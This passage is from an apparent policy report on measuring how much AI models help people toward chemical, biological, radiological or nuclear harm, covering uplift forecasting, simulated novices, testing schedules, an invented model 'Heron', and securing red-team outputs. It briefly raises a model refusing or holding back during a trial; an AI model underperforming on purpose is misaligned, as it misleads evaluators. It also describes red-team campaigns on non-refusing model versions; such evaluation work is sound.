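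r_leaders = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, it is only about 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues want to predict uplift itself. They propose a regression, a formula fitted to past trials. With the usual intercept β₀ added, it is

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. The suggested benchmarks differ by domain. Biology would combine graduate-level exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions, and computer security would use general coding tests and tests of writing exploits.

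### Three trials and a perfect fit

Anthropic's virus-reconstruction trials are one of the few public series that use the same task for several models. These results come from the Opus 4.5 system card. The last column is the second divided by the third.

| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift ratio | Implied score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
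| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 |

A regression with an intercept and two predictors has three unknowns. Three trials supply three equations, so almost any two predictors will fit perfectly. For example, take the number of letters in "Sonnet" or "Opus" and the version number:

U = 1.44 − 0.205 × letters + 0.30 × version

This formula gives exactly 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97, although the length of a model's name has nothing to do with biology. Because the fit leaves no error, it also provides no way to calculate how wrong the next forecast might be.

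With the version number as the only predictor, the three trials leave one spare data point for estimating the error. The version number explains 81% of the variance in the ratios, but its forecast for Opus 4.6 is 2.1, with a 95% prediction interval from −1.8 to 6.0, which includes negative values that a ratio cannot take. A benchmark score is a more sensible predictor, but with only three trials it would have to fit almost perfectly to give a useful interval, and researchers who try enough benchmarks will find one that fits that well by luck.

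More trials would make the forecast much more precise. Suppose the results scatter around the fitted line with an estimated standard deviation of 0.2. The forecast for a model with an average benchmark score then has a margin of about ±2.9 with three trials and ±0.5 with ten. The margin is wider for a new model, because its scores are usually above those of every model in the data.

The ratios are also unreliable, partly because they depend on the comparison group. People using Opus 4 scored 24% higher than those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio rose by 38% because the people without a model did worse. People using Opus 4.5 scored another 34% higher, but the ratio rose by only 8%, since both groups in that trial had four days instead of two. A model's benchmark scores can't predict how well people will do without it, so it would make more sense to forecast the score of people using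 the model and divide it by a common baseline.

Published figures also change. Anthropic's next card gives the Opus 4.5 group an average of 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the comparison group's score stayed the same, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.80, just below that of Opus 4. Using the comparison score of 0.34 would also lower the rough estimate for Opus 4.6 from 1.8 to about 1.7.

Repeating a trial can change the result even more. For drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card and 1.5 for the same model from the Claude 4 card. That difference is nearly as large as the whole range in the table. The result of a small trial can also depend on one person, as it did in Reflection AI's. If the random error in each trial is as large as the real differences between models, even a perfect predictor can explain only half the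 variance in the results.

Researchers normally check a forecasting method by backtesting, which means fitting it to older models and seeing how well it predicts newer ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a backtest of a method that predicts scores on one benchmark from another measure of ability. The method fits an S-shaped curve to the best-performing models, so a predicted score always stays between 0% and 100%. A public leaderboard supplies scores for many models on the same tests, but uplift research has no comparable source of data.

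Opus 4.6 allows a very crude backtest. It did better than its predecessor on SecureBio's creative biology questions, but the experts who used it in the virus trial scored lower. A forecast based on those questions would have gone in the wrong direction, while one based on the long virology tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, would have gone in the right one. In the next comparison, a forecast based on the Virology Capabilities Test would also have gone in the right direction. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, the score on that test rose from 0.483 to 0.574 while critical failures in the virus trial fell from 6.6 to 4.3. Two comparisons can't establish which test is the better guide, and researchers who choose the test after seeing the results can make either forecast look good.

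### Checking the proxy tasks

Even an accurate forecast of a trial's result would apply only to a proxy task. Measuring uplift on the real task would be unethical, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating how likely a proxy is to be valid from how closely it resembles the real task.

They describe each task with 18 numbers, which cover the thinking and knowledge it requires, its resources and its risks. A formula with a weight for each number turns two such descriptions into a similarity score S. A logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

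P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

Their example compares designing a protocol for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They assume β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, and calculate a similarity of 0.78. These values give a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid.

With the same coefficients, a proxy with no similarity to the target still has a 68% chance of being valid, and a similarity of 1 raises this only to 91%. Most of the 88% therefore comes from the assumed intercept. Vaccaro and colleagues say the coefficients are only illustrative and researchers would have to estimate the real ones from data.

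The similarity formula has a problem that data would not fix. As printed, it multiplies by the weights once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling every weight halves the similarity. For the two tasks in the example, the similarity is 0.06 if every weight is 1 and 1.08 if every weight is 1/18. The paper doesn't state the weights it used to get 0.78. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but with equal weights it gives these two tasks 0.90, even though their risk ratings are very different. It will give most pairs of tasks a high similarity when all the ratings are positive.

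The paper also sets two different standards for validity. The main text requires an R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variance in results on another task. This is equivalent to a correlation above 0.5. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variance.

Checking either standard would take many trials. A correlation for one pair of tasks requires uplift results from several models on both. With ten models, that means 20 trials, and a measured correlation of 0.5 would still have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. The appendix also calls for measuring uplift on the target task, which proxies are meant to avoid. The main text's more practical suggestion is to test whether a proxy predicts results on other safe tasks that resemble it.

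The most useful pair of tests would probably be a written and a laboratory version of the same harmless task, run with the same models. Anthropic warns that success at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success at carrying it out. If scores on the written version don't predict laboratory success with a harmless microbe, there is little reason to trust them for a dangerous one.

### Where scores and uplift come apart

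People often fail to use a model's full ability. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this loss on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, by comparing the accuracy of two models alone, people alone, and people after talking to one of the models. The model's accuracy on a question correlated at only 0.26 to 0.27 with how much it improved people's answers, so it explained about 7% of the variance in improvement.

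Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it. Many users left out important information or asked a slightly different question. Among questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but the user got wrong, the model had given the user the right answer only 36% of the time.

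These correlations compare questions, whereas the proposed regression compares models. The comparison between models is more encouraging, because the stronger model also helped people more. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points when people could consult the model immediately, and to 5 when they had to try the question first.

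*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and were asked what was wrong and what care to seek. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models' scores on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models.

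A novice in a biology trial may likewise not know which details to mention. This would help explain why, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat the novices using them. But the medical participants received £2.25 each and had little reason to persist. A determined attacker with months to practise would probably use more of the model's ability.

Written tests also leave out the practical skill that laboratory work requires. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Test scores could predict the first three reasonably well and the last two badly, and a regression on one overall ratio would hide this difference.

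One formula is also unlikely to work for all four CBRN domains. Gupta and colleagues found that a model often affected the scientific and operational parts of a plan differently. They argue that scientific help matters more for chemical and biological risks, and operational help more for nuclear smuggling. A biology exam might therefore be a reasonable predictor of uplift for chemical and biological risks but useless for nuclear smuggling.

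Saturation also limits the forecasts, because scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose that models scoring 60% and 80% on a test had uplift ratios of 1.2 and 1.6. A straight line through those points reaches 2.0 at a score of 100%. If a human trial starts only when the forecast is above 2, no model can trigger one, however much help it gives. Before models saturate the test, evaluators need to replace it and refit the regression, which requires old models with both human results and scores on the new test.

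New tools can raise uplift even if the model's test scores stay the same. Hong and colleagues warn that their laboratory results may not apply to models with such tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of several AI agents that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, and BioMARS, which uses a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. A regression fitted to trials with chatbots would probably underestimate what novices could do with these tools, because their lack of skill would matter less.

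### Simulated novices

Replacing the participants with language models would avoid much of the cost of a human trial. A simulated novice is a model instructed to act like someone who knows little about the subject. It asks the model under evaluation for help, then submits an answer. A good simulated novice has to fail where a real one would, unlike an automated attacker, which tries to get as much as possible out of the model under evaluation.

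We found no published comparison of simulated novices with human participants on CBRN tasks. The best evidence comes from other fields, and the medical study by Bean and colleagues is among the most discouraging. They repeated their experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the right care, and did not predict which conditions people would identify.

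Training a simulator on real conversations helps it predict real users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues trained one on conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely three predictors tracked real users' accuracy on the test questions that had enough answers.

| Predictor | Correlation for GPT-4o users | Correlation for Llama users |
|---|---|---|
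| The model's accuracy alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated users before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated users after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated users were a worse guide than asking the model the question directly, because they made too few human mistakes. After training they were better, though only slightly for Llama. The test questions were new, but both models had appeared in the training conversations. CBRN evaluators would need the simulator to work with a new model, and this experiment doesn't show that it would.

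*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated and real customers asking an AI agent to handle shop orders. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did. If CBRN evaluators upgraded their user simulator between two evaluations, they could mistake a change like this for a rise in uplift.

The simulation's errors also depended on task difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones in the United States. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with real ones. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They classed a task as hardest if all five simulated runs failed, but a task with a true success rate of 20% would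 fail all five about a third of the time. This selection effect can't readily explain the gap on moderately difficult tasks.

The simulation also matched some people better than others, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated novice could similarly be less accurate for people whose writing differs from its training text, including attackers working in a second language.

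*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides the strongest case in favour. It used 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing a document. When the simulated users had profiles describing a real user's background and writing style, their ratings of the AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements. That may be good enough for choosing between assistants, but uplift depends on whether a person succeeds at the task, and someone can rate an assistant highly and still fail.

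Measuring uplift also requires a comparison group without the model, which is hard to simulate for CBRN tasks. A language model told to act ignorant still knows a lot of biology, and some of that knowledge may slip into its answers. Suppose a model raises real novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, a ratio of 3. If simulated novices succeed 50% of the time without help and 70% with it, the ratio is only 1.4, although the gain is the same 20 points. The simulation would then make a dangerous model look much safer than it is. Evaluators could avoid this by measuring the unaided success rate in real people and simulating only the group with the model.

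The written tasks that Zhang and colleagues used would be a good place to start a proper validation of simulated novices, since real novices have already done them with and without models. Researchers could give simulated novices the same questions and models, then check whether they do well on the same questions as the real novices and make similar mistakes. For laboratory work, a simulated novice could at most predict what a person would ask and decide, not whether the person would contaminate the sample.

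### What a rough predictor can do

A predictor that is too weak to estimate uplift may still be good enough for choosing which models experts should evaluate. Suppose a developer or government institute has many models, including smaller and specialised versions, but can run expert evaluations on only a quarter of them. The table shows what share of the top quarter by true uplift it would catch by choosing the top quarter by automated score, assuming that scores and uplift are both normally distributed.

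| Correlation between score and uplift | Experts test a quarter of the models | Experts test half of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 81% |

If automated scores had a correlation of 0.6 with human uplift, experts who tested only the top-scoring quarter of models would see more than twice as many high-uplift models as they would by choosing at random, but would still miss nearly half of them. The scores are therefore a good way to set priorities, but they are weak evidence that the remaining models are safe. A low score is more reassuring if the model is also weaker than one that has already had a reassuring result in a human trial.

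Using scores this way also requires less precision than a regression does, because an evaluator needs only a rough ranking to choose between two models for the next trial. Three noisy trials can't establish whether a ratio is 1.8 or 2.2.

Developers could improve the predictor by including the same older model in each new trial. If people using that model score much higher than in the previous trial, the task, graders or participants have probably changed, and researchers can adjust for this before comparing model generations. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend publishing the scores of people alone, the model alone and people with the model, along with confidence intervals. They suggest that government AI institutes pool results from different companies and run shared forecasting models. Pooling is probably the quickest way to get from three comparable trials to ten, provided the companies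 agree on a common task.

Evaluators should also send the experts a few randomly chosen low-scoring models. If experts see only high-scoring models, evaluators won't find out how many dangerous models the automated tests miss.

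## Deciding when to repeat each kind of test

Evaluators who can rank models by automated score still have to decide how often to run each kind of test. Anthropic alone released at least ten new or updated models between February and November 2026, far too many to run a human trial on each.

### Three tiers of testing

The schedule below combines what research on grading, elicitation and human trials suggests with practices that some companies already have. No developer is known to follow all of it, and the intervals are judgements. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A serious checkpoint is one that the developer might release, use widely inside the company or train further into a product.

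| Test | When | What experts do | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automated tests, on a version that does not refuse | At every serious checkpoint | Write the tests and regrade a small random sample | Whether to start preparing safeguards |
| Automated attack campaign, with fixed scenarios and an open search | Before each release | Grade a random sample and read the most alarming answers | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |
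| Human trial with a comparison group | About once a year, or on a trigger | Grade the results without knowing who had the model | Whether automated scores still track uplift |

Tests at checkpoints can give a warning months before release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for computer security. This evidence and a security incident that summer made OpenAI's work on safeguards for every stage of training more urgent. A biological capability could appear just as early, while only staff and internal agents are using the model.

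The yearly trial is worthwhile even if nothing triggers it, because evaluators can set triggers only for changes they have thought of.

OpenAI's published process comes closest to this schedule. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, alongside expert-led "deep dives". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the deep dives are less frequent. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs scalable tests before deployment and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Low scores can help rule a capability out, but high scores don't establish that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming and expensive outside evaluations. The framework allows for risk assessment during development, but it doesn't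 require tests at every checkpoint or set an interval for human trials.

Anthropic has a fixed interval for reports, which is different from a fixed interval for tests. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. System cards still accompany individual releases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Risk Reports go further than the cards by also assessing the overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

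These rules have a gap for models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days if such a model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but the rule doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may well test for those capabilities at that stage, though outsiders can't count on hearing the results before release.

Anthropic varies its testing with the strength of the model, from automated tests alone for Haiku 5.5 to exercises with human participants for Mythos 5.2.

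Anthropic's early experience also shows the risk of a short, rigid interval. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Rushing can spoil a trial even more easily, which is a good reason to combine a long interval with triggers.

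### What should trigger a new trial

Each of these changes makes the results of an old human trial less applicable to a new model. After some of them, evaluators should take a cheaper step before running a new trial.

| Trigger | Why the old trial may no longer apply | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A score outside the range of the models used to fit the predictor | Any forecast of uplift is now an extrapolation | Plan a human trial of the new model |
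| Saturation | A much stronger model could get almost the same score | Introduce a harder test and run it on old and new models |
| Falling agreement between the grader and experts | A change in the score may come from grading errors | Have experts grade more answers, then repair the grader |
| New tools or laboratory access | People may be able to do more with the same model | Repeat the tests with the new tools |
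| An expert finding that the automated campaign missed | The campaign may have missed a whole skill | Add the finding to the fixed scenarios and rerun them |

A model can fall outside the predictor's range even when each of its scores is similar to those of earlier models. Suppose every model with results from human studies did about equally well at planning and troubleshooting. A new model that scores 40 on planning and 60 on troubleshooting is unlike any of them, even if some scored about 40 on both tests and others about 60 on both. Evaluators should therefore check the combination of scores as well as each score separately.

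Evaluators need to distinguish a real fall in agreement between the grader and the experts from chance variation. Suppose they agreed on 86% of 200 answers from the last model. With 200 answers from the new model, agreement would have to fall by about seven percentage points, to 79%, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Evaluators can easily miss new tools because a company can add them without a new model. Connecting an existing model to a laboratory robot won't trigger a checkpoint test, so the team launching the product has to notify the evaluators. Tools from other companies matter too, since a user can combine them with the model.

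Three of these triggers depend on noisy measurements, so they will sometimes go off when nothing has changed. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a developer makes ten releases a year, it should expect 1.5 false alarms a year (3 × 10 × 0.05). Repeating the measurement on fresh answers before starting a trial would cut this to about one every 13 years. But it would also miss more real changes, because if each measurement has an 80% chance of detecting a change, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to strengthen safeguards after the first alarm and start the expensive trial after the second.

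Developers should write down the triggers for repeating a test before they see the results. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. The triggers would fit naturally in that document, and publishing them would let outsiders check whether the company acted on them.

### A warning line below the threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to start building them before a model reaches the threshold, at a lower score called the warning line. In an invented example, evaluators judge that a score of 70 on their automated tests corresponds to the threshold. They expect scores to rise by 3 points a month, run the tests every 3 months and need 2 months to add safeguards. They also allow for a measured score that is 4 points too low.

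Warning line = threshold score − monthly gain × (months between tests + months to add safeguards) − error

Warning line = 70 − 3 × (3 + 2) − 4 = 51

The line has to be this low because a model that scores just under 51 could have a true level as high as 55, and the developer would not act on that score. Three months later, the model would be at 64, the next test would give a score above the line, and the developer would start work on safeguards. The safeguards would be ready two months after that, when the model had just reached 70.

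Testing every month would raise the line to 57, as would preparing the safeguards in advance so that the developer could switch them on at once. A higher line means fewer months of unnecessary restrictions for legitimate biologists. If the developer instead waited for the results of a six-month human trial before starting work on the safeguards, the line would fall to 33. A trial is therefore better used to review safeguards than to decide whether to start building them.

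The 4 points of error account only for noise in the score. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If later elicitation usually adds 5 points, the line should be 46 to allow for that gain.

The calculation fails if capability jumps suddenly, because the line allows for 15 points of real gain in five months. Suppose a model scores 50, and the next training run adds 22 points at once. The developer learns of the jump only at the next test, when the model scores 72. By then it is past the threshold, and the safeguards are still two months away.

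Progress is uneven enough that the average rate can badly underestimate gains over a short period. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4.6 scored about 48% in February 2026, Mythos Preview about 57% in April, and Mythos 5.1 only 58% in September. The average gain over those seven months was about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, scores would have risen by 3 points between February and April, but they rose by 9.

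Anthropic's first policy similarly called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions in future.

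A developer can be more cautious by using the largest gain it has seen between two tests instead of the average. If that was 15 points rather than the expected 9, the line falls to 45. The next jump may still be larger, so the developer also needs a plan for a model that crosses the threshold without warning. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to promptly reducing interim risk if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The company could do this by delaying a release or by sending biology questions to an older model. A company that publishes its model's weights has to address this risk before publication.

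### One model through a full cycle

Heron is an invented model whose developer uses the warning line of 51. Earlier models with results from human studies scored between 30 and 55 on the automated tests, and Heron's immediate predecessor scored 47.

The first serious checkpoint, in January, scores 50, so the developer continues as normal. In March another checkpoint scores 54, which is above the warning line, so the developer starts work on safeguards that should be ready in May. The final version scores 58 in April. Since no model with human results has scored above 55, the developer also begins recruiting for a trial.

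In May the developer runs the attack campaign on a version of Heron that does not refuse. Experts grade a random 200 of the 2,000 answers and agree with the automated grader as often as before. After correction for the grader's errors, 31% of the answers are correct and usable, compared with 22% for the predecessor. One specialist notices that Heron can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, which the text-only campaign did not test. The evaluators add photographs to the fixed scenarios and rerun them on both models. At the end of the month the developer releases Heron with the new safeguards.

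The human trial runs over the summer, using a harmless laboratory exercise and a version of Heron without safeguards. 33 of 60 novices succeed with only the internet, compared with 35 of 60 with Heron. The uplift ratio is 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.45. The top of that interval is below the margin of 1.5 that the developer chose beforehand, so the trial rules out an uplift that large on this task.

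The automated tests had indicated the opposite, with Heron scoring 11 points higher than its predecessor. This conflict could have several causes, each calling for a different test, so the developer shouldn't just average the two results.

| Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|
| Chance hid a modest gain | Repeat the trial with more people |
| Heron improved at skills that the exercise did not require | Compare scores skill by skill, then run a proxy task that needs the improved skills |
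| Novices did not draw out what Heron knows | Have Heron do the written parts alone, and give new participants more practice |
| Most people failed at manual work | Record where each person failed, and repeat those steps with experienced laboratory workers |
| Heron refused or held back during the trial | Read the logs, and compare its answers when the same task looks like ordinary work |
| The automated score rose because answers had leaked or the grader was too lenient | Give both models new private questions and have experts grade the answers |
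| The comparison group had more help than before | Check for hidden use of AI, and include the predecessor in the next trial |

It makes sense to start by checking the logs and running the new questions, which takes days or weeks. The logs contain no refusals, and Heron still leads on questions it cannot have seen. If the lead had disappeared, the developer would have had good reason to distrust the automated score and rely more on the trial.

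Next, the evaluators have Heron do the written parts of the exercise alone. It earns 80% of the points, while participants using it earned 58%. In the transcripts, many novices never told Heron exactly what had gone wrong. The developer therefore runs a second trial in which everyone first gets two weeks of practice with their assigned tools. This time 34 of 60 people succeed with the internet and 46 of 60 with Heron. The ratio of success rates is 1.35, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.76.

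Practised users therefore seem to benefit from Heron, and the second trial can't rule out a ratio of 1.5, so the developer keeps the safeguards. It is less clear that practice caused the change, because the difference between the two trials is small enough to be chance. Giving some people practice and others none within the same trial would show whether it did.

The second trial ends the following spring. The results come too late to inform Heron's release, but its successor is already in testing. The developer adds both results to the data behind its predictor, noting how much practice people had, and uses them to interpret the successor's scores before its release.

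### Who could carry the load

Developers have to run most of the checkpoint tests, because outsiders seldom have access to unfinished models. The auditing work for experts is manageable. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 200 answers per release, auditing ten releases a year would take 500 hours. Separate audits for all four CBRN domains would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year, though no single specialist could cover all four.

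Human trials need many more people. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 22,000 hours of participants' time in Hong and colleagues' trial would cost about $550,000, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost about $1.9 million. Neither figure includes staff or materials. A large developer can afford this, but it may struggle to find enough graders. Amazon's study used around 70 specialists. Developers could shorten the delay after a trigger by keeping a list of screened volunteers, a trained panel of graders and a trial plan that an ethics board has already approved.

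Contractors already do some of this work. Deloitte graded plans for Anthropic, and Nemesys Insights ran studies for Amazon. Research organisations also have relevant staff. Steph Guerra said in an October podcast from RAND (2026) that RAND's team includes biosecurity and biotechnology specialists, AI engineers and policy analysts.

It is hard for testers to be independent if the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic requires that external reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue. It asks for their comments within 30 days, which is enough time to examine existing evidence but not to run a human trial.

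Government institutes could run shared trials and compare models from different companies. Guerra helped build the US government's capacity to test models for national security risks at NIST, the federal standards agency. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the money is meant to support the institute's testing and research. Even a small share could pay for several large uplift trials, but the institute covers many other risks, and the announcement doesn't set aside an amount for CBRN.

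Governments are also best placed to test nuclear capabilities. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and that it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater.

In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that a government or another third party provide a common set of tests for specialised biological models. This would save each developer from building its own. The centre also suggested first reviewing models without testing their outputs, then using the results to choose which models to evaluate. Chatbots would need different tests, because biological models often produce protein or DNA sequences instead of text.

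The company contributions listed for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab include no cash that the lab could spend on participants or graders. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 24 October, gives the lab's funding as £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in company commitments. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

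The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports a second aim, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's broader description includes understanding and preventing threats, some of them made possible by AI, but the announcement doesn't require the lab to test frontier models before release. For now, its £300 million should not count as evaluation capacity. If the lab took on that work, it would need clear rules to protect its independence, because it would be testing models from companies that supply much of its computing.

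## Handling dangerous outputs and reporting results

Anyone who runs an automated red-teaming campaign ends up holding dangerous material. A specialist who probes a model for a day produces a few transcripts, while the campaign in the invented Heron example produced 2,000 answers, about 620 (31%) of them correct and usable. The automated grader had scored every answer, so a thief could sort the file and start with the highest-scoring answers.

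The scores attached to the outputs may be more dangerous than the number of outputs. Novices often can't tell a sound protocol from a fluent one that would fail, and they could use a graded archive to tell them apart. The scoring guides are hazardous too, because they list the steps an answer needs and the errors that would ruin it. The evaluators also have an automated attacker and perhaps a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Someone who stole both could generate new answers without the archive.

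### Containing the material

Most of the controls are ordinary security practice. Evaluators can run the model, attacker and grader on machines without an internet connection. Agents that need to search the web can use a saved collection of pages instead, though they may score too low if a page they need is missing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 100,000 human-verified web documents in one evaluation. Anthropic did this for reproducibility, but it would also help with isolation.

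Outside evaluators who access a model through the developer's servers can't isolate it, because every prompt and answer passes through the developer's systems. Their contract should specify which of the developer's staff may read this traffic and how long the developer keeps it.

Few people need to see the answers. An engineer can run the campaign using only scores and error messages, and each expert can receive only the answers they have to grade. Evaluators should store the scoring guides separately. They should also keep a log of who opens each file, and those people should not be able to edit it.

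Deleting answers reduces the damage from a theft, but evaluators need some of them to check the grader later. In the Heron example, they could shrink the archive by almost 90% by keeping only the 200 answers that experts graded and any that need further investigation. They have little reason to keep everything, since software can easily regenerate answers while the model is still available.

Vetting should cover contractors and expert graders as well as employees. Nationality can matter, because under US law showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague can count as an export. SecureBio takes legal advice on export controls and reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

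Before testing starts, the evaluators and the developer should agree on whom to tell about a serious finding, how quickly, and through which channel. They should also agree on what happens if the developer does nothing, for instance that the evaluators inform a government institute after a set number of days. The first warning can usually describe the kind of help the model gave without including the answer. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it needs the warning before publication.

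### Knowledge that has to stay inside government

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information on designing and making nuclear weapons and on producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Officials have long held that this includes information a private person works out independently, though the courts have never fully settled the point. A company could therefore store restricted data just because its model answered a question correctly. Its staff might be unable to tell, since confirming the answer could require classified knowledge.

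For radiological weapons, the restricted details mostly concern how particular sites guard and transport strong radioactive sources. Graders outside government could judge the physics of a plan but might not know whether it would defeat a site's security.

In these areas, people with security clearance may have to write the questions and scoring guides, grade the answers on government systems and release only what they can declassify. In the best-known public example, Anthropic began working in April 2024 with national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet and could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a pilot programme lasting until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive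 nuke info* (2024).

Anthropic's later account of the project gives no results from this red-teaming but explains how the findings led to a new safeguard. The NNSA compiled a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was running on a limited amount of Claude traffic by 21 August 2025.

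Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas harmful nuclear conversations are rare in real use. The false alarm rate is therefore especially important, but the test measured it imprecisely. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be nearly 4% at 95% confidence. Anthropic did find false alarms in real traffic, when the classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A later step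 that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon is security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good argument against the fear that Claude will recite secrets, but a weaker one against the possibility that Claude could help someone combine and apply public information. The NNSA's red-teaming may have produced evidence about this, but outsiders can't see it.

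### Secrecy and independent checks

Chemical and biological evaluations involve a milder version of the same conflict. Withholding questions and answers keeps them away from attackers and makes it harder for developers to train on them. But then outsiders can't check whether the questions were relevant, the grades were right, or the evaluators left out an inconvenient result.

For example, *BioVeil MATRIX* gives only a severity level from 0 to 3 for each system and category of request, and withholds the prompts and answers. The two AI agents tested reached level 2 or 3 in every category, while the ordinary chatbots mostly stayed at 0. But both agents had helped draft the prompts, so the prompts might have favoured requests the agents were likely to answer. Readers would need to see the prompts to check this.

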